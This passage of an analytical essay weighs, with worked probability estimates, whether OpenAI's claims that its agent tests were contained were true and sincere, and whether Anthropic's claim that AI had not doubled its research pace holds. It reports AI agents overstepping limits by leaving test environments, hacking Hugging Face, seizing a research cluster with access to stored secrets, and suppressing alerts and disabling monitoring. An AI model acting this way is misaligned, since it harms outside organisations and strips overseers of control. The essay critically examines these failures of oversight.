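The 28 July statement is more troubling. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of one of its own research clusters, which it treats in its technical report as separate from the Hugging Face attack. Axios reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets. It is hard to see why this was less severe than what happened to Hugging Face, unless OpenAI meant only attacks on other organisations. That reading is possible because the surrounding text is mostly about outside services, but readers could not have learned from the sentence how much the agents had done inside OpenAI.

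### Whether the tests were under control

OpenAI could have checked its claim about containment by attacking its own barriers and searching logs for forbidden connections. But earlier models didn't test those barriers well, because they usually stopped when something blocked them. The barriers may have been good, but their record with those models doesn't prove it. OpenAI's older assurances may therefore have been accurate about models that didn't try to escape, yet poor evidence about models that did.

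Suppose an observer initially thought it 50% likely that the tests were under control, and suppose OpenAI had given this assurance ten times. The number ten is invented, because the state says only "repeatedly". If there was a fresh test before each assurance, the repetition formula gives a likelihood ratio of 2.4, which raises the probability from 50% to 71%.

Then a victim reports a serious breach, and OpenAI confirms that its models were responsible. Suppose this had a 2% chance of happening if the tests were under good control and a 50% chance if they weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, and the whole calculation is:

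posterior odds = 1 × 2.4 × 0.04 = 0.096

Odds of 0.096 to 1 equal a probability of about 9%. One breach outweighs ten assurances because the breach is 25 times as likely under poor control as under good control, while the assurances together are only 2.4 times as likely under good control as under poor control.

| Assumption that changes | Probability that the tests were under control |
|---|---|
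| None | 9% |
| All ten assurances relied on one test, so their ratio is 1.22 | 5% |
| The observer began at 90% | 46% |
| Even a well-run laboratory had a 10% chance of such a breach | 32% |
| The observer began at 90% and a well-run laboratory had a 10% chance | 81% |

In July, an observer who had trusted OpenAI to begin with, and who thought such accidents can happen to careful companies, could therefore reasonably have kept some of that trust. That person's view should depend heavily on whether the breach was isolated.

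### Later disclosures and California's suit

California's complaint says OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Clubic's account of the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public, at most about a third. Other cases in the complaint involve databases of software code, informational websites and foreign government systems.

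The state reports the count as an admission by OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that these are the company's own reports and not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A "loss of control" might be a break-in or an agent opening a web page it was supposed to leave alone. The number of tests also matters, since 80 cases in a million test runs would be one in 12,500, although a single case can involve hundreds of agents, as the Hugging Face attack did.

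Suppose, allowing for those doubts, that OpenAI had a 5% chance of reporting so many cases if its tests were under good control and a 50% chance if they weren't. That ratio of 0.1 would reduce the 9% to about 1%, and the trusting observer's 81% to about 30%. These figures give the evidence slightly too much weight, because the Hugging Face attack is presumably one of the 80 cases, but the assurance would still be credible only under very favourable assumptions.

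California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026, accusing them of unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. The state wants a court order changing how OpenAI works, the return of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted ten assurances as ten violations, the penalties on the two named defendants would total $50,000, so the order and the profits matter far more to OpenAI.

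OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that since the attack the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He told the Associated Press that the effort included publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards, and creating a framework to identify when agents depart from instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's Office.

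The state disputes that. Its complaint says that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports the state's claim that OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions". According to Clubic, the complaint describes OpenAI's first answer to the state's subpoenas as a 14-page letter with no documents attached. OpenAI could be open with the public about the attack it has admitted but guarded about the rest, especially when it expects a lawsuit.

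No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. Even if California won, that might not prove that OpenAI lied, because the state's unfair competition law can cover a statement that was likely to mislead the public even if the speaker didn't mean to mislead anyone.

### Whether OpenAI believed its assurances

The complaint leaves open whether OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs that its agents had escaped, and a judgement of OpenAI's honesty depends mostly on which it did.

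The invented figures behind the ratio of 2.4 can also be used to estimate whether OpenAI was honest. They start with a 60% chance that it was. Suppose its claim turns out to be false. If OpenAI ran a new test of its barriers before each of ten assurances, the chance that it was honest falls to about 4%, because an honest company would almost certainly have found the problem. If it relied on one test throughout, the chance falls only to about 51%.

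The observer has to make the same assumption in both calculations. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it tried to break its own barriers before each public statement, so it is more realistic to assume a single test. That assumption lowers the probability that the tests were under control from 9% to 5%, and makes an honest mistake much more plausible. This is a weak defence, because it means the company kept repeating a claim it had hardly checked.

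The warning signs affect only the assurances that OpenAI gave after the signs appeared. The observer has no reason yet to move from 51% for a statement from early 2026, but does for one from June or early July, because by then some staff had seen agents get online. If 30% of sincere developers and 60% of strategic ones would fail to act on such signs, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and the probability that OpenAI was sincere falls to about 34%.

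OpenAI's explanation, if true, makes the signs less damaging. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. This is believable in a large company. But on-call staff had identified the message board on 27 June, eight days before the incident, and the company already knew from its long-running model that a persistent system could find a way out of confinement within an hour.

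The company also had a reason to avoid delaying the tests. They resumed on 7 July, and GPT-5.6 went on sale on 9 July, according to Forlini. One of the models in the attack was GPT-5.6 Sol. No public evidence connects the launch with the decision to resume testing, but an investigator should ask the people who made that decision whether the launch influenced it.

| What internal records might show | Ratio in favour of sincerity | Probability that the later assurances were sincere |
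|---|---|---|
| Staff saw the signs, and nobody knows how far the news spread | 0.5 | 34% |
| The people who approved public statements never heard about them | 0.8 | 46% |
| Those people understood the signs and repeated the assurance anyway | 1/8 | 12% |

The state rightly presents OpenAI's late discovery of the attack as proof of poor monitoring, but it is weaker evidence about OpenAI's sincerity. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, which suggests that it didn't yet know its own models were responsible. That is good evidence against a deliberate cover-up in the days after the attack. But a company that called its tests secure without caring whether they were would have been just as surprised.

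OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the earlier warnings and admitting that some "could have triggered an earlier response". How much credit is hard to judge, because the METR and Redwood investigators published their own report the same day and several state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. All three earlier warnings fall outside those dates, so the most important evidence about OpenAI's sincerity still comes from OpenAI itself.

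Based on the public evidence, the assurance was very probably false, but it is unclear whether OpenAI believed it. The most useful documents would be the staff reports from late May, 27 June and 5 July, a record of who read them, and any messages about the wording of public statements.

OpenAI's newer promises need a separate assessment. In August it said it was building more isolated test environments and spending much more on monitoring. On 20 September another agent left its test environment, and staff took two more hours to intervene, according to Clubic's summary of the complaint. In October, the Associated Press reports, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn monitoring off. The disclosure was candid, but it gives the observer little reason to assume that the promised improvements have worked.

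### Anthropic's claim about the pace of its research

In its system cards of July and September 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. The claim matters because AI systems that greatly speed up AI research could produce dangerous abilities faster than people can test for them. In November, Anthropic decided that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed its threshold for AI research.

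"Sustained doubling" leaves an observer to fill in several details. One is the starting point. If AI made development 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and another 1.5 times as fast by the autumn, development would be 2.25 times as fast as before AI help. Anthropic could truthfully report that the speed had doubled since before AI help, or that it had not doubled since early 2026. The observer also needs to know how long a gain must last to be "sustained", and whether Anthropic is measuring how fast its staff work or how fast its models improve.

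A reasonable testable version is "As of September 2026, Anthropic's models were improving less than twice as fast as they would have without AI help, on average over several months." A finding that they had improved more than twice as fast over, say, three months would refute it.

Anthropic can only estimate how much AI speeds up its research, because nobody can watch the same company do the same research without AI. It can time individual tasks, ask staff, or compare recent progress with earlier years. Each method has a weakness. For example, staff may misjudge how much AI helped them, and progress may speed up because the company bought more chips.

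### Whether 26% is compatible with no doubling

In September, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, with people supervising, up from under 1% in February. A reader might expect a dramatic change in speed from that, so the figures may at first seem like evidence against Anthropic's claim.

The two figures can both be right. If Claude completes its 26% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 74% at their old speed, the work takes 74% of the time it used to, and the pace rises by a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35. For the pace to double, people would have to finish their 74% in half the original time, which means working 0.74/0.5, or 1.48, times as fast on everything they still lead.

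Many of them do use AI for that work, so a doubling is quite possible. However, the calculation also overstates Claude's effect by assuming that it finishes its share instantly. Some of what Claude leads may be extra work that nobody would have bothered to do before and that adds little to progress. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, so the 26% may also be too high or too low.

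The share's growth is more worrying than its level. If it continued to rise by about 25 percentage points every six months, it would pass 50% around February 2027. If half the work were done instantly, the pace would double even if people worked no faster on the rest. Few trends stay that steady, but this one is a reason not to reuse September's answer in the next card.

### What Anthropic gains from each figure

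Anthropic benefits from telling regulators that progress has not doubled. Crossing its threshold would bring extra duties under its own safety policy and probably closer attention from governments. Investors may prefer the opposite message, because a company whose product improves itself quickly sounds valuable. Anthropic published the 26% figure about a month before its share-sale filing of 26 October.

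Each figure therefore suits a different audience, but that isn't evidence that either is false. An observer should compare the system cards with the filing's description of how AI speeds up Anthropic's work. If Anthropic told investors that AI had more than doubled its pace over the same period, one statement would be wrong, and the company could be liable for it.

The 26% is also some evidence of sincerity, because a company trying to hide rapid progress would have had good reason not to publish it. This evidence is weak because the figure is useful to investors. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic's staff privately believe the pace has doubled. Motivated belief is a greater worry than lying. Repeating the finding adds little unless Anthropic made a new estimate for each card.

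### What METR's estimate supports

The best outside evidence is METR's estimate of a speed-up of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

To turn this into a probability, the observer has to assume a distribution for the true factor. Suppose that its logarithm follows a bell curve, that the factor is equally likely to be above or below 1.9, and that there is a 5% chance it is above 3. The logarithm then has a standard deviation of about 0.28, and the probability that the factor is below 2 is about 57%. This barely depends on what METR meant by "possibly", because a 10% chance of exceeding 3 would give 56%.

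If the observer gives Anthropic's own November finding a likelihood ratio of 1.22, the figure for one assurance after one weak test, the probability that Anthropic is right rises from 57% to about 62%. That is much less confidence than a plain statement in a system card suggests.

The July and September findings are more credible because AI was probably helping less then. Suppose, as a guess, that the factor grows by 5% a month and was 1.9 in November.

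| Date | Central estimate of the factor | Probability that it is below 2 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 1.56 | 81% |
| September 2026 | 1.72 | 70% |
| November 2026 | 1.90 | 57% |
| January 2027 | 2.09 | 43% |
| March 2027 | 2.31 | 30% |

On these figures, Anthropic was probably right in July and September, and would probably be wrong if it repeated the claim in January. But the claim is about a "sustained" doubling, so it fails only once the pace has stayed above 2 for a while.

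METR's figure may also measure something different from Anthropic's yardstick. If it describes how much faster people work, models may be improving more slowly than it suggests, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. If half of a project's time is spent waiting, making the other half 1.9 times as fast raises the overall pace only to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1.9), or about 1.3 times. On that reading, Anthropic's claim would be fairly safe. An observer who wants to rely on METR's estimate would need to know what it measures before considering the difference between 1.9 and 2.

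### What would change the verdict on Anthropic

A second measurement would help most. If another independent estimate for the same period, with the same uncertainty, came out at 2.5, the probability that the factor was below 2 would fall from 57% to about 33%. An estimate of 1.5 would raise it to about 81%. METR could repeat its study with the same method, which would also show whether the factor is growing.

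Anthropic could make its claim easier to check by publishing how it calculates the pace of development, including the starting date, and by saying in advance how many months the pace must be above 2 to count as sustained. It could then give outsiders the records they need to repeat the calculation. If it will not say what result would count as a doubling, an observer should treat "not yet" as an opinion.

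If Anthropic drops the sentence about a sustained doubling from its next card without replacing it, or raises the threshold to a tripling, the observer should suspect that the original claim no longer holds. Until then, the observer can treat the July and September findings as probably true and probably sincere, but the same claim about a model released in 2027 would need new evidence.
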